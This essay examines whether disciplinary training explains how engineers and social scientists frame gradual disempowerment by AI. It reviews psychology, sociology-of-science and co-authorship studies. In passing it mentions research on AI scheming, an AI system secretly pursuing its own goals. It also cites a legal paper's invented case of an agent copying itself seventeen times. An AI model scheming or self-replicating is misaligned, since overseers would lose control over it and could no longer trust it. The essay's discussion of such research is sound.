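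In an earlier study, Jennifer Wiley (1998) asked people to find a word that goes with three others, such as "plate", "broken" and "shot". The answer is "glass", but a baseball fan thinks of home plate and gets stuck on "home". The more people knew about baseball, the worse they did on such misleading items. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg (1989) changed the rules of bridge and found that deep changes hurt experts' play more than novices', although the experts still played better overall. Bilalić and colleagues object that these studies did not test experts at what they were expert in, since knowing baseball doesn't make anyone an expert at word puzzles. The objection is fair if the question is whether chess masters are rigid at chess. But a machine-learning researcher who writes about the state, or an economist who writes about neural networks, is also applying knowledge outside their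 own field, so Wiley's baseball fans may be the better comparison for them.

### Formulating the problem to suit the method

In *Selective Perception* (1958), the management researchers DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon had participants identify a problem themselves, rather than giving them one as a chess puzzle does. Twenty-three executives from one large manufacturing company, who were attending a training course, read a long business-school case about a steel company. The case contained many facts and little comment on them. Dearborn and Simon then asked each executive to name the steel company's most important problem, and to think about the company as a whole rather than as a member of a department.

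Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Four of the five production executives named the need to clarify the company's organisation, compared with four of the other 18. The three people who named human relations worked in public relations, industrial relations and the medical department.

This is close to what Kaplan described, and it is the experiment that most resembles the dispute over disempowerment, since people read the same facts and named different problems. But the study is so small that little of the sales result would remain if two of the sales executives had answered differently. It also can't separate what executives had learned from what they were doing at the time. Three of the four accountants named sales, and those three had jobs that involved analysing how profitable products were, so their answers matched their current work rather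 than their training. A sales executive may likewise name sales because he has sold things for 20 years, because his bonus depends on it, or because he spent that morning on it. The same ambiguity applies to an alignment researcher at an AI company, who has both an engineer's training and an employer with an interest in technical solutions.

James Voss and colleagues (1983) compared people from different academic fields by asking them to imagine that they headed the Soviet ministry of agriculture and had to raise crop productivity, which had been low for several years. Schunn and Anderson's *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* describes the four groups: political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised in other regions such as Latin America, chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic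 policy.

Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was before proposing a few abstract solutions. The chemists and the undergraduates spent little time on this and proposed many concrete measures. Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument.

Political scientists who knew little about Soviet farms still framed the problem much as the specialists did, which suggests that a discipline teaches people how to approach a question as well as facts about it. The chemists' results are harder to interpret. The law of the instrument predicts that they would treat the harvest as a matter of soil and fertiliser, but Schunn and Anderson report differences in how long people spent on the problem and how abstractly they answered. On these measures, the chemists resembled undergraduates more than they resembled people applying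 a rival method. Schunn and Anderson add that the chemists may have had the same reasoning skills as the political scientists but known too little about collective farms to use them, for example to analyse the farms' incentives.

Voss had also done much of the framing by specifying in the question what was wrong (low output), who could act (the minister) and what would count as a solution (more crops). A peasant might have asked why the ministry controlled the harvest at all, but nobody in the experiment had to decide whether that was the real problem. The dispute over AI disempowerment is largely about what the real problem is.

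Jan Maarten Schraagen (1993) tested people whose training was more similar. He asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Some specialised in the senses and others in different branches of psychology. Schunn and Anderson report that both groups worked more systematically than students did. But the designs by psychologists from other branches, though logical, were unlikely to work for practical reasons that the specialists knew about. This failing differs from the one in Kaplan's law, because these outsiders saw the right problem and reasoned well about it. A political economist could make the same criticism of an alignment researcher's plan for a new democratic procedure, and the alignment researcher could make it of a plan for a citizens' assembly to choose a model's objectives.

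Mumford, Antes and colleagues (2010) ran the largest comparison of fields, *Cross-Field Differences in Creative Problem-Solving Skills*. They gave problems to 258 doctoral students in the health, biological and social sciences and scored the answers on skills such as defining the problem, combining concepts and generating ideas. Scores differed between the three fields, but not between beginners and more experienced students.

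If doctoral training gradually shaped how people define problems, we would expect experience to matter. Perhaps the training has its effect very early, or perhaps each field attracts people who already think in its way. Studies that follow the same people through their training could better distinguish between these explanations. Mumford's study also measured how skilfully students defined problems, while Kaplan's law is about which problems they define. The problems were relevant to the students' fields, so subject knowledge may also have raised their scores. No engineers took part, so we can't tell from this study whether engineers and social scientists differ in this way.

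### Failing to notice the rest

Dearborn and Simon's evidence doesn't quite support their view that the executives they studied perceived mainly what concerned their own departments. An executive who named sales as the main problem may also have noticed the confused organisation and the unhappy workers, but ranked them second and third.

James Walsh (1988), in *Selectivity and Selective Perception*, recorded managers' entire work histories, whereas Dearborn and Simon had used only the managers' departments. He also measured the managers' belief structures, meaning the concepts they used to think about business, and assessed in three ways how they handled information about an ill-defined business decision. He found much less bias than Dearborn and Simon did, and concluded that managers were not the narrow thinkers other researchers had assumed.

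Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, systematically repeated both studies and traced the disagreement to the studies' procedures. Managers who were encouraged to identify more problems perceived more broadly. Dearborn and Simon had asked for the single most important problem, so they got narrow answers.

This should make us careful about inferring what researchers can see from what they publish. A research paper usually defends one main contribution, so it resembles an answer to Dearborn and Simon's question. Neither the feed-ranking papers nor Kasy's book lists everything the authors think is wrong with social media. One could easily adapt the experiment by Beyer and colleagues to this dispute by giving engineers and social scientists the same account of a town that automates its offices. Half of them would be asked for the main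 problem and half for every problem they can find, to see whether the two professions still differ among those asked for every problem.

The bias might not disappear altogether. Beyer and colleagues found that the links between managers' areas of experience and what they perceived were mostly negative, and suggest that experience may produce "selective imperception" as well as selective perception. A career in finance, for example, may make a manager miss other kinds of problems more than it makes him see financial problems everywhere. They did not find that belief structures explained the link, as Walsh and others had proposed, so the cause remains unclear.

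The effect looks weaker again outside the classroom. In *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, a field study of top executives, Waller, Huber and Glick (1995) found that experience in a particular business function had no effect on which changes the executives perceived in their organisations' environments. Executives at work talk to colleagues from other departments and read the same newspapers, while Dearborn and Simon's participants had only the case and their own judgement. A researcher who spends most of her time with people from her own field may fall somewhere between the two.

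The best direct evidence of people failing to notice something comes from chess. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe an experiment that tracked the eyes of Candidate Masters as they studied the position with the smothered mate. After finding that mate, the players said they were looking for a shorter solution. They sincerely believed this, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares needed for the better solution. Bilalić and colleagues think the first idea directs attention to whatever fits it, which then makes the idea look better supported than it is.

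If that happens in research too, asking people to be open-minded will not help much, because they already believe they are. Bilalić and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, that the same mechanism may explain why political experts hold on to their theories after events have proved their predictions wrong, a pattern that the psychologist Philip Tetlock documented. But a few seconds of eye movement are weak evidence about a research career, during which referees, rivals and students can all point out what a researcher has overlooked.

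Some people may also prefer not to see problems that they can't solve. In 2003 the historian Robert Kagan, writing about European and American attitudes to military force, reversed the proverb by saying that people without a hammer don't want anything to look like a nail. Similarly, a political economist who can't retrain a language model might want the flaws in its training to be unimportant, and an engineer with no influence over company law might want the same of ownership. This would be wishful thinking rather than trained incapacity, and none of these experiments tests for it.

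### When the familiar tool is the right one

People usually work on problems that their tools can solve. Bilalić and colleagues describe the Einstellung effect as the downside of a mechanism that normally serves people well. Past experience quickly supplies a good answer, and searching for a better one every time would be inefficient. They write that without such shortcuts, people would have to approach every situation as if it were new.

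Training can also lead people to consider more possibilities. *Problem Solving in a Natural Task as a Function of Experience* (Lancaster and Kolodner, 1987) describes how three student mechanics diagnosed faults that an instructor had introduced into cars. The beginner got one of four right, the intermediate student three of six and the most advanced three of four. The beginner considered an average of three possible causes per fault, and the other two considered at least five. Three students are too few to establish much, but the pattern doesn't fit the idea that specialists consider fewer possibilities.

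In 1963, when researchers were starting to simulate human personality on computers, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby cited Kaplan's law and agreed that the computer program might be the hammer of the day. But he thought people had to try it to judge its value. The same applies to describing an economy as "aligned" or "misaligned". An unfamiliar use of a tool sometimes fails and sometimes starts a new field, and outsiders who object before anyone has tried it may be showing a trained incapacity of their own.

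Specialists can also divide a problem between them on purpose. An engineer who finds that a chatbot's training rewards flattery can do something about it within months, and would probably achieve less by campaigning for public ownership of AI companies. A lawyer who understands trade secrecy is more useful working on the law than on the training data. If each knows that the other's part of the problem exists, the fact that they work on only one part isn't evidence that they fail to see the rest.

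The defence is strongest where mistakes show up quickly. A mechanic knows by the end of the day whether the car starts, and even novice chess players mostly avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. Mistakes about gradual disempowerment would show up much more slowly, and a familiar remedy could do what it was designed to do for years while the disempowerment continued. Engineers might make chatbots flatter people less while offices went on replacing their staff. A government might take over the data centres and then let the software make more of its decisions every year. In both cases the specialists, like the chess players who had found the smothered mate, would have a solution that worked and little reason to keep looking.

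## How do research communities decide what counts as knowledge?

A researcher who comes to see a problem differently usually can't act on the new view right away. She needs data, equipment, colleagues with the right skills, and a journal or conference whose reviewers will accept the result. Her field supplies all of these, and it may have developed them to study the problem as it was previously understood.

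The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina calls the practices and arrangements by which a field makes and accepts knowledge its epistemic culture. In *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, she compared two experimental sciences to see how much these cultures can differ. She and her assistants studied physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and a group of molecular biologists in Germany. Both groups call their work empirical, but she found that they mean very different things by it.

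### Physicists and molecular biologists

The physicists made protons collide with antiprotons and looked for rare particles in the debris. Most such particles last a tiny fraction of a second, and the physicists knew them only from signals in a detector several storeys high. Nearly all the signals came from something else. When they searched for the Z particle in the early 1980s, they kept less than one collision in ten billion. The upgraded detectors took data in only four runs between 1987 and 1990, each about four months long. The physicists spent more of their time designing, building and testing the equipment, and above all working out how it behaved.

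A molecular biologist handles her material every day, growing cells, breeding mice, and heating, freezing or dissolving samples. The biologists told one another to do experiments in person, because people who had not been present tended to misread the results. If another laboratory had got a procedure to work, they preferred travelling there to reading its protocol.

In many sciences, a careful measurement counts as evidence by itself. The physicists thought a measurement meant nothing until they had combined it with theory and simulation. To find the strength of the strong nuclear force, for example, they first measured how often a certain particle appeared together with one jet of debris, compared with how often it appeared with none. Then they simulated the whole experiment on a computer, detector included, to see what this ratio would be for each possible strength of the force, *α*. Their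 result was the value of *α* at which the two ratios agreed:

$$R_{\text{simulated}}(\alpha) = R_{\text{measured}}$$

The two groups also dealt with mistakes differently. In early 1991, physicists had about 45 rival descriptions of how smaller particles are distributed inside a proton, and no way to tell which was right. They ran their analysis with as many as possible and treated the spread of the answers as part of their margin of error. The list of possible errors grew longer as an analysis improved, because the physicists had identified more of them.

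When a reaction failed in the biology laboratory, the biologists changed the procedure in several ways and kept whatever worked, instead of compiling such a list. They often didn't find out what had gone wrong. Knorr Cetina compares this to evolution, in which mutations arise blindly and the environment selects among them. She considers the biologists' approach no less effective. If a virus that biologists use to carry a gene into a cell produces the wrong protein, they have to make the virus again because they can't correct the result by calculation.

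Molecular biologists kept individual credit for their own findings. In *How Superorganisms Change*, Knorr-Cetina describes how physicists, by contrast, spoke at conferences on behalf of a whole collaboration, sometimes about work they had not done themselves. At a 1991 meeting of one CERN experiment, a member passed round a list of everyone who had given talks in the previous four years, so the group could decide whose turn it was. Physicists looking for a job might also get priority.

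She adds that physicists settled many disagreements before they had any results. The most important choices came when a collaboration formed and designed its detector, because the design determined what data anybody would have for the next decade or more. Even then, physicists often avoided making decisions openly. One physicist, unsure whether to replace an old computer, asked the manufacturer how the reliability of such machines declined with age, because he wanted a curve that would help make the choice obvious.

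### Why one change of mind may not be enough

Biologists could not simply adopt the physicists' way of handling error. They would argue that they soon reach the limits of what they can understand about a living organism, and that their tools, largely made of living material, have the same limits. They also can't compute their reactions as physicists compute what happens in a detector. Knorr Cetina concludes that biologists could work like physicists only if many parts of their field changed together, though she doesn't say that this is impossible.

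Her conclusion extends the law of the instrument. Kaplan's scientist formulates problems to suit the techniques he has mastered, so he might take up different problems if he mastered other techniques. But his techniques also have to fit his equipment, his colleagues' skills and the results that his field accepts. Suppose an engineer at an AI company reads Kasy and decides that the real problem is who chooses the company's objectives. She still has a training run to finish, and reviewers at her next conference will still ask whether her method beats the existing ones. If she resigned, her replacement would have the same computers and face the same reviewers.

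Access to data can have a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues could study 1.5 million conversations with Claude because Anthropic holds them. A political economist who wanted to search the same conversations for signs that Claude favours Anthropic's interests would need the company's cooperation.

In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), her book on the same two sciences, Knorr Cetina points out that laboratories seldom study objects as they occur in nature. They work with extracts, traces and purified versions, away from the original surroundings. The Claude transcripts are purified in this sense. The researchers took them out of the users' lives and reduced them to ratings, and could then compare a huge number of conversations. But a transcript doesn't show whether the user's employer is about to replace her unless she mentions it, so the data lacked much of what the power framing is about even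 before the analysis began.

Knorr Cetina studied two natural sciences, so her fieldwork doesn't show that epistemic cultures shape how people frame political problems. She deliberately used each science to bring out what was peculiar about the other, a method better suited to finding contrasts than similarities. She makes one comparison with social science. When sociologists have several theories about the same thing, she says, they form camps and argue. She asks whether they would ever treat the variation between theories as a measure of how wrong they might be, as the physicists she studied did.

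Nobody could do this yet for disempowerment, because Kasy would first have to agree with Kulveit and colleagues on something to measure. The physicists' 45 descriptions all yielded predictions of the same quantity.

### What the builders of AI left out

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did long fieldwork among people who built expert systems. These were programs that imitated a specialist's judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis, by applying a large set of rules. The builders got the rules by interviewing specialists, a process they called knowledge elicitation.

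Forsythe noticed that the AI researchers she studied used the word "work" narrowly, to mean building systems. They didn't count meetings, grant applications, or even the interviews that supplied the systems' knowledge. They found the interviews boring but necessary. They also didn't think of the secretaries and administrators, who were women, as members of the lab. Forsythe called this habit "deleting the social".

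Forsythe thought the builders' habit of overlooking the social side of their work affected the programs as well as the people. Expert systems often did well on familiar cases and then failed abruptly on slightly different ones, which the builders called falling off the "knowledge cliff". They saw this as a purely technical problem, but Forsythe argued that it also came from their unspoken assumptions and the selective way they gathered knowledge. People who overlook the social side of their own work may well overlook it in a doctor's work too. Fieldwork can make that connection plausible, but it can't show how many of the failures had this cause. Rules written in advance would probably have missed unusual cases whoever had written them.

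Systems that learn from data have long since replaced expert systems, but Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, found some of the same attitudes in 75 interviews with technologists between 2021 and 2023. When he asked which parts of their jobs they considered a chore, they most often named the paperwork for releasing a system, which included ethics questionnaires. After one machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out how to complete this paperwork for one product, her colleagues left it to her every time.

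Widder argues from interviews that ethical concerns gained authority when people expressed them in numbers or in a standard technical format, such as a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. Concerns based on personal experience of a technology carried less weight. Widder doesn't deny that measurement can help. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how facial recognition performed on people of different genders and skin types, and witnesses later cited their results to the US Congress. Widder found some of his interviewees through other interviewees, so they were not a representative sample. He has also campaigned against surveillance technology.

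A preference for numbers would put the power framing at some disadvantage in AI research. An engineer can measure how often a chatbot flatters its users and report that a new training method halves the rate. There is no obvious way to measure whether the wrong people chose what to train the chatbot for, and nobody could refute that claim by running the model again.

Philip Agre, who took his PhD at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988, tried to change AI research from the inside. He later became a social scientist, and in 1997 he published an account of the move. In the AI he knew, a result was a working system whose method looked original and widely useful, and the field told its own history mainly as a series of such systems. Colleagues often described philosophy as a failed project and the social sciences as sterile, because neither had AI's precise methods.

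Agre thought this confidence was understandable. AI researchers had produced programs far more sophisticated than any earlier mechanical account of thought, and had stayed up many nights to get them running. If a critic showed that one program didn't really reason or plan, the researchers could agree and build a better one. They were committed to the method of building mechanisms, so they didn't mind much when a particular mechanism failed. They also tended to assume that critics had failed to understand some basic point.

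For several years Agre tried to give the field what he called a critical technical practice, in which people would keep building systems but also examine the assumptions in their designs. He had unusual freedom to try. A foundation that supported military research paid for his first five years of graduate study and didn't mind that he spent many months reading philosophy and literary theory, and MIT gave wide latitude to students it thought clever. He still found it extremely hard to stop thinking as his colleagues did, and he eventually left computing.

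His story fits Knorr Cetina's conclusion, since he changed his mind and the field largely carried on. But it is one man's memoir, and he warns that readers might misinterpret it. His colleagues may also have had good reasons for ignoring him. Most AI researchers have since replaced the rule-based programs of his student days with neural networks. This suggests that the field can change a great deal when something works better by the field's own standard, although a critic who questions that standard has a harder task.

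But AI researchers have never entirely agreed on that standard. In a 2015 article in *Social Studies of Science*, the sociologist Hoffman studied two academic AI labs whose members were torn between understanding intelligence scientifically and building technology that people could use. Researchers who want to understand a system may be more patient with questions that don't lead to a product.

### How AI safety produces knowledge

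Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of epistemic culture to AI safety. They analysed how the field's members develop and maintain their community through social, intellectual and organisational practices in four areas: online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They start with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the online forums, chooses a career in reducing risks from AI, and ends up building language models at a technology company while reading the forums in her spare time.

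The forums also have their own ways of deciding who counts as an expert. According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, writers join the AI Alignment Forum by earning the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on its more open parent site, LessWrong. The moderators say having a job in AI alignment isn't enough. Newcomers can also train with a mentor through the MATS programme, where applications rose about twentyfold in three years.

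Forecasting lets people discuss events that have no data yet. A forecaster can put a probability on most people losing their economic influence by a certain year, and others can argue about the number. Prizes can reward the same kind of reasoning. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, published its views on AI as probabilities and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change them. Someone who objected that the fund shouldn't have so much influence over the subject would have struggled to turn that objection into a winning entry. The fund closed after FTX went bankrupt later that year, but the community that reasons this way survived.

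Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another and turn shared moral convictions into technical solutions and policy advice. They trace these convictions largely to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to related ideas about humanity's long-term future. They think the community's influence will last because its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

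Ahmed and colleagues described this community in depth but did not study others, so they can't say which of its practices are distinctive. Economists, for example, also circulate papers long before any journal has reviewed them. Ahmed and colleagues also did not measure the community's influence, though other writers cite them as if they had established it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, for instance, presents the culture they describe as driving much of today's research and policymaking on AI.

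How people define AI safety also matters. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge research and whom the public treats as experts. They think AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and that many of its researchers would accept this definition. In practice, those researchers often concentrate on catastrophes or treat safety as a branch of engineering, so research on the private concentration of power tends to seem marginal to AI safety or outside it. If so, a researcher could leave out Kasy's subject without rejecting his argument.

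Kulveit and colleagues are a partial exception, since they wrote about economic and political power for readers in AI safety. They framed the subject in terms of alignment and catastrophe, which would help a paper count as AI safety under the narrower definition.

### What counts as a result in law and political economy

A legal scholar usually works with doctrine, the body of rules that courts have drawn from statutes and earlier decisions. She has a result if she can show that a rule covers a new situation, or that it fails there and needs replacing. Judges rely on precedent, so she looks for earlier cases that resemble the new one and explains why the differences do or don't matter.

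*How to Count AIs* tests legal rules with an invented story about an agent that copied itself seventeen times. An engineer might ask how likely the story is, but for a lawyer, one clear example may be enough to show that a rule has a gap. Legal scholars also don't always depend on expert review, since students edit most American law reviews.

Political economists often compare countries or periods, as in Acemoglu and Johnson's account of early industrial Britain and the research on rentier states. A historian can trace how a change came about and who resisted it. But the cases are few and differ in many ways, so critics can nearly always suggest another cause.

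Many economists want a causal estimate, a measure of how much one thing changed because of another. One common method compares a place where something happened with a similar place where it didn't. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans arrived in the United States, and many settled in Miami, increasing its labour force by about 7%. The economist David Card compared Miami with four other cities and found almost no effect on less-skilled workers' pay or unemployment. George Borjas later looked at a narrower group of workers and found a large fall in wages. Both accepted that such a comparison could settle the question but disagreed about how to make it.

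One could use the same method to study disempowerment. Suppose region A automates its benefits offices and region B doesn't. In A, the share of complaints that lead to a changed decision falls from 40% to 30%. In B it falls from 40% to 37%, perhaps because both regions have cut their budgets. The estimated effect of automation is the change in A minus the change in B:

$$(30 - 40) - (37 - 40) = -7 \text{ percentage points}$$

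The estimate holds only if region A would otherwise have changed as much as region B did. Both sides of the dispute would be interested in it, since it concerns how responsive the state is. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push nearly every country towards automation, which would leave no region B to compare with, and the outcome they fear most hasn't happened. An economist who insists on causal estimates could therefore say little about that outcome. A forecaster could make many predictions about it, but would have few ways to check them soon.

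Each standard therefore makes some parts of the problem easier to study. Engineers can compare two versions of a chatbot in an afternoon, so they can learn a lot about chatbots. Lawyers can examine a company's rights over its data before anything goes wrong. Researchers in either field may then assume, without argument, that the part they can study is the main part.

### Who writes papers with whom

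If research communities have separate standards, their members should seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested this for AI safety and AI ethics in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. In their description, safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective when AI does harm, and worry about deceptive systems and human extinction. Ethics researchers tend to blame institutions that build old injustices into technology, and ask whose values a system serves. This contrast resembles the one between the design and power framings, although AI ethics is more often about bias and fairness than about ownership.

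The researchers began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that weren't actually about either subject. That left 6,442 papers. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 609 as mixed. The researchers labelled authors the same way, based on their papers, and studied the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

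Their main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that stay within a group. With *SS* for the number of links between two safety authors, *EE* for links between two ethics authors and *SE* for links across the divide, it is:

$$h = \frac{SS + EE}{SS + EE + SE}$$

Of all co-author links, 83.1% were between researchers in the same group. If the groups were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, the share would be about 50%. It was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall share is higher than both because a link between the groups counts against each group but appears only once in the total. For every such link, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so about 4.9 of every 5.9 links were within one group.

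The 83.1% figure probably overstates the split. Authors get their labels from the same papers that link them, so writing a safety paper together pushes both authors towards the safety label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also removes this effect, so the check can't measure how much of the 83.1% comes from it. Also, 51% of the authors they studied had matched keywords from both lists. The published percentages leave no remainder for a mixed group, so the calculation apparently assigned each of these people to one side. We can't conclude that four in five collaborations involve only people who never write about the other subject.

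They also looked at chains of co-authors that connect the two groups. The table compares the results for the real network with the results after they shuffled the labels.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes between safety and ethics authors that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
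| Pairs of safety and ethics authors connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that a few people connect the two communities. But the shuffled figures are almost as high, which suggests that a few prolific authors connect the whole network, regardless of subject. The last row is better evidence of a gap, though not a huge one. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and data with the version they presented at a 2026 conference, so other researchers can check the calculations.

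The study provides less evidence about engineers and social scientists. All twelve conferences are about AI, machine learning or language technology, so it omits law reviews and journals of economics, political science and sociology. It also sorts people by the subjects of their papers rather than by their degrees. Widder, for example, trained in computer science, but his criticism of AI's reliance on numbers, published at one of the twelve conferences, would probably put him on the ethics side. If computer scientists are this divided, something other than their degrees must explain the division.

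Roytburg and Miller mention two complaints that may help explain it. Ethics researchers say that a preoccupation with future catastrophe takes money and attention from people AI already harms. Some engineers reply that they can't tell from a call for justice what to change in a model. The engineers' complaint is partly about what counts as a result, since Agre describes an idea in AI as a method of building something.

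### Has insularity helped AI safety?

One argument for a separate community is that it let researchers work on alignment when the established fields ignored it. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer. Without their own forums, charities and training programmes, alignment researchers would have had to persuade those academics to publish, hire or fund them, and might never have got started.

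Insularity also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Peer review isn't always worth the wait, since some overworked academics have used ChatGPT to do their reviewing. On the forums, researchers often get detailed public criticism within days, for free.

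A small community can mistake its own agreement for evidence. A paper quoted in Transformer compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the study of ape language 50 years ago. It warns that a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into a model's behaviour. Researchers in language technology have also complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with the conferences where those methods were published.

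Shared funding also ties the community together. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the article's criticism comes from a publication fairly close to the community. Commercial interests add to the problem inside AI companies. A former OpenAI researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its drawbacks.

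There may be a political drawback as well. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published after a violent attack that AI safety groups condemned, suggests that a technical community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn people's fear into political action. This is speculation about one attack, but the taxes and regulations that Kulveit and colleagues propose would need support from voters who don't read the Alignment Forum.

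Nobody can rerun the past 20 years with a more open community, so the evidence on both sides is mainly interviews and examples. The argument from exclusion has weakened now that AI safety is, according to Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. Gradual disempowerment is an especially poor subject for a closed group. Krueger found that AI safety researchers outside universities gave three main reasons for not publishing at mainstream machine-learning conferences, and one was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. That may be true for researchers who study the inside of a language model, but it probably isn't for those who want to know why governments listen to the people they tax.

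## Does training cause the difference, or does something else?

An alignment researcher who blames disempowerment on badly designed systems may have learned to think that way while studying computer science. Or she may have chosen computer science because she already liked fixing mechanisms. Perhaps her employer pays for technical work and would not pay for a plan to break up AI companies. She may also have always distrusted governments, and so avoided both a political science degree and any remedy that relies on the state.

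A person's training, the views she held before university and her salary could each partly explain how she sees the problem. If her training is responsible, a good course in political economy might change her view. The course would do much less if she already held that view before university, and it might do nothing if her salary depends on her holding it.

### What would tell the explanations apart

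Suppose a survey scores people from 0 to 10 on how far they blame ownership, as opposed to design, for disempowerment. The gap between social scientists and engineers when they graduate is the gap when they started, plus the difference between how much each group changed:

$$G_{\text{end}} = G_{\text{start}} + (\Delta_{\text{soc}} - \Delta_{\text{eng}})$$

If social scientists' scores rise from 6 to 7 during their studies and engineers' scores fall from 5 to 4, the gap grows from 1 to 3, so two-thirds of it arose during their studies. A survey of graduates alone would show the gap of 3 but not how much of it existed when they enrolled.

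A growing gap would still be weak evidence that the teaching caused it, since students also take summer jobs, make friends and read the news. The best evidence comes from cases where students are randomly assigned to the training.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training changes people | Students who start out alike grow apart, and a course changes the people whom chance puts on it | The gap is there on the first day and never grows |
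| People choose fields that suit their views | New students in the two fields already disagree | New students in both fields give the same answers |
| Employers and funders reward certain framings | People change their framing when they change jobs or funders | Engineers at companies, universities and trade unions all frame the problem alike |
| Political conviction drives both field and framing | Engineers and social scientists who shared the same politics before university agree | The gap remains among people who shared the same politics |

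### Do engineering students lose interest in the public?

For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed 326 engineering students at MIT, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Smith College and Olin College from their first year until 18 months after graduation. She asked how important it was to them to improve society, be active in their community, promote racial understanding and help people in need, and averaged the answers into a score for "social consciousness". The score fell during their studies, and concern for public welfare did not recover among those who went into engineering jobs.

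*Trained to Disengage?* (Cech 2010), an earlier analysis of 245 students at the same colleges, also reported what students thought mattered for a successful career. Between the first and third years, their average rating for understanding how people use machines fell from 4.28 to 3.55 out of 5, and for understanding the consequences of technology from 4.39 to 3.94. These falls are much larger than the fall in social consciousness. But a question about successful careers is partly about what employers reward. A student who has spent a summer at an engineering firm may lower her rating because she has seen whom the firm promotes, even if she cares as much as before.

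Cech blames the decline in engineering students' social consciousness on a "culture of disengagement", in which engineers treat social concerns as irrelevant to "real" engineering. First-year students rated their programmes' emphasis on the foundations of maths and science at 3.73 out of 4, and the emphasis on the policy implications of engineering at 2.91. Students who saw little emphasis on ethics, policy and the humanities tended to lose more of their social consciousness. Cech concludes that the programmes caused the decline.

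Cech has weaker evidence for that conclusion than for the decline itself. The analysis adjusted for which college students attended, so it mainly compared students at the same college who described its programme differently. Those descriptions may reflect differences between the students as much as the teaching. Even with college and gender included, the model accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how much students' social consciousness changed. Students who came to see less emphasis on ethics over time also ended up with higher scores than others. Cech interprets this as resistance to the programme, but the students who care most may simply be the hardest to satisfy.

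For *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (2024), Howland, Jesiek and colleagues surveyed students at Arizona State, Brigham Young, Purdue and the Colorado School of Mines between 2015 and 2019. They included four questions very similar to Cech's and found almost no change.

| | Cech | Howland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the comparison | 326 | 278 |
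| Largest group | MIT (55%) | Colorado School of Mines (42% of those who answered all three surveys) |
| Women | 47% | 35% of those who answered all three surveys |
| Social consciousness, first year | 2.94 | 2.97 |
| Social consciousness, final year | 2.74 | 2.95 |
| Change | −0.20 | −0.02 |

Cech's fall is modest, at about 0.3 of a standard deviation if one works the spread of first-year scores back from the published standard errors. The change in the later study is about a tenth of that. Two samples could differ this much by chance, so it is worth dividing the difference between the two changes by its own standard error:

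$$\frac{(2.940-2.737)-(2.971-2.952)}{\sqrt{0.038^2+0.049^2+0.036^2+0.036^2}} \approx \frac{0.184}{0.080} \approx 2.3$$

Researchers usually start to doubt that a result is due to chance at a value of about 2. The calculation is rough and probably cautious, because it ignores that the same students answered twice, which normally makes a change easier to measure. It also assumes that both studies used the same scale, but Cech's 2010 paper describes a four-point scale in the text and a five-point scale in a table.

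Current events may explain part of the disagreement. The students in Cech's 2010 analysis started college in 2003, and the item that fell furthest was promoting racial understanding, from 2.59 to 2.20. That item rose in the later study, and Howland and colleagues point out that their students lived through the 2016 presidential election and an intense national debate about race. Their sample may also have been unusual, since people who volunteer for a 25-minute survey about ethics probably care about ethics more than most. Only 226 of the 757 students answered all three surveys, although those who dropped out had started with similar scores.

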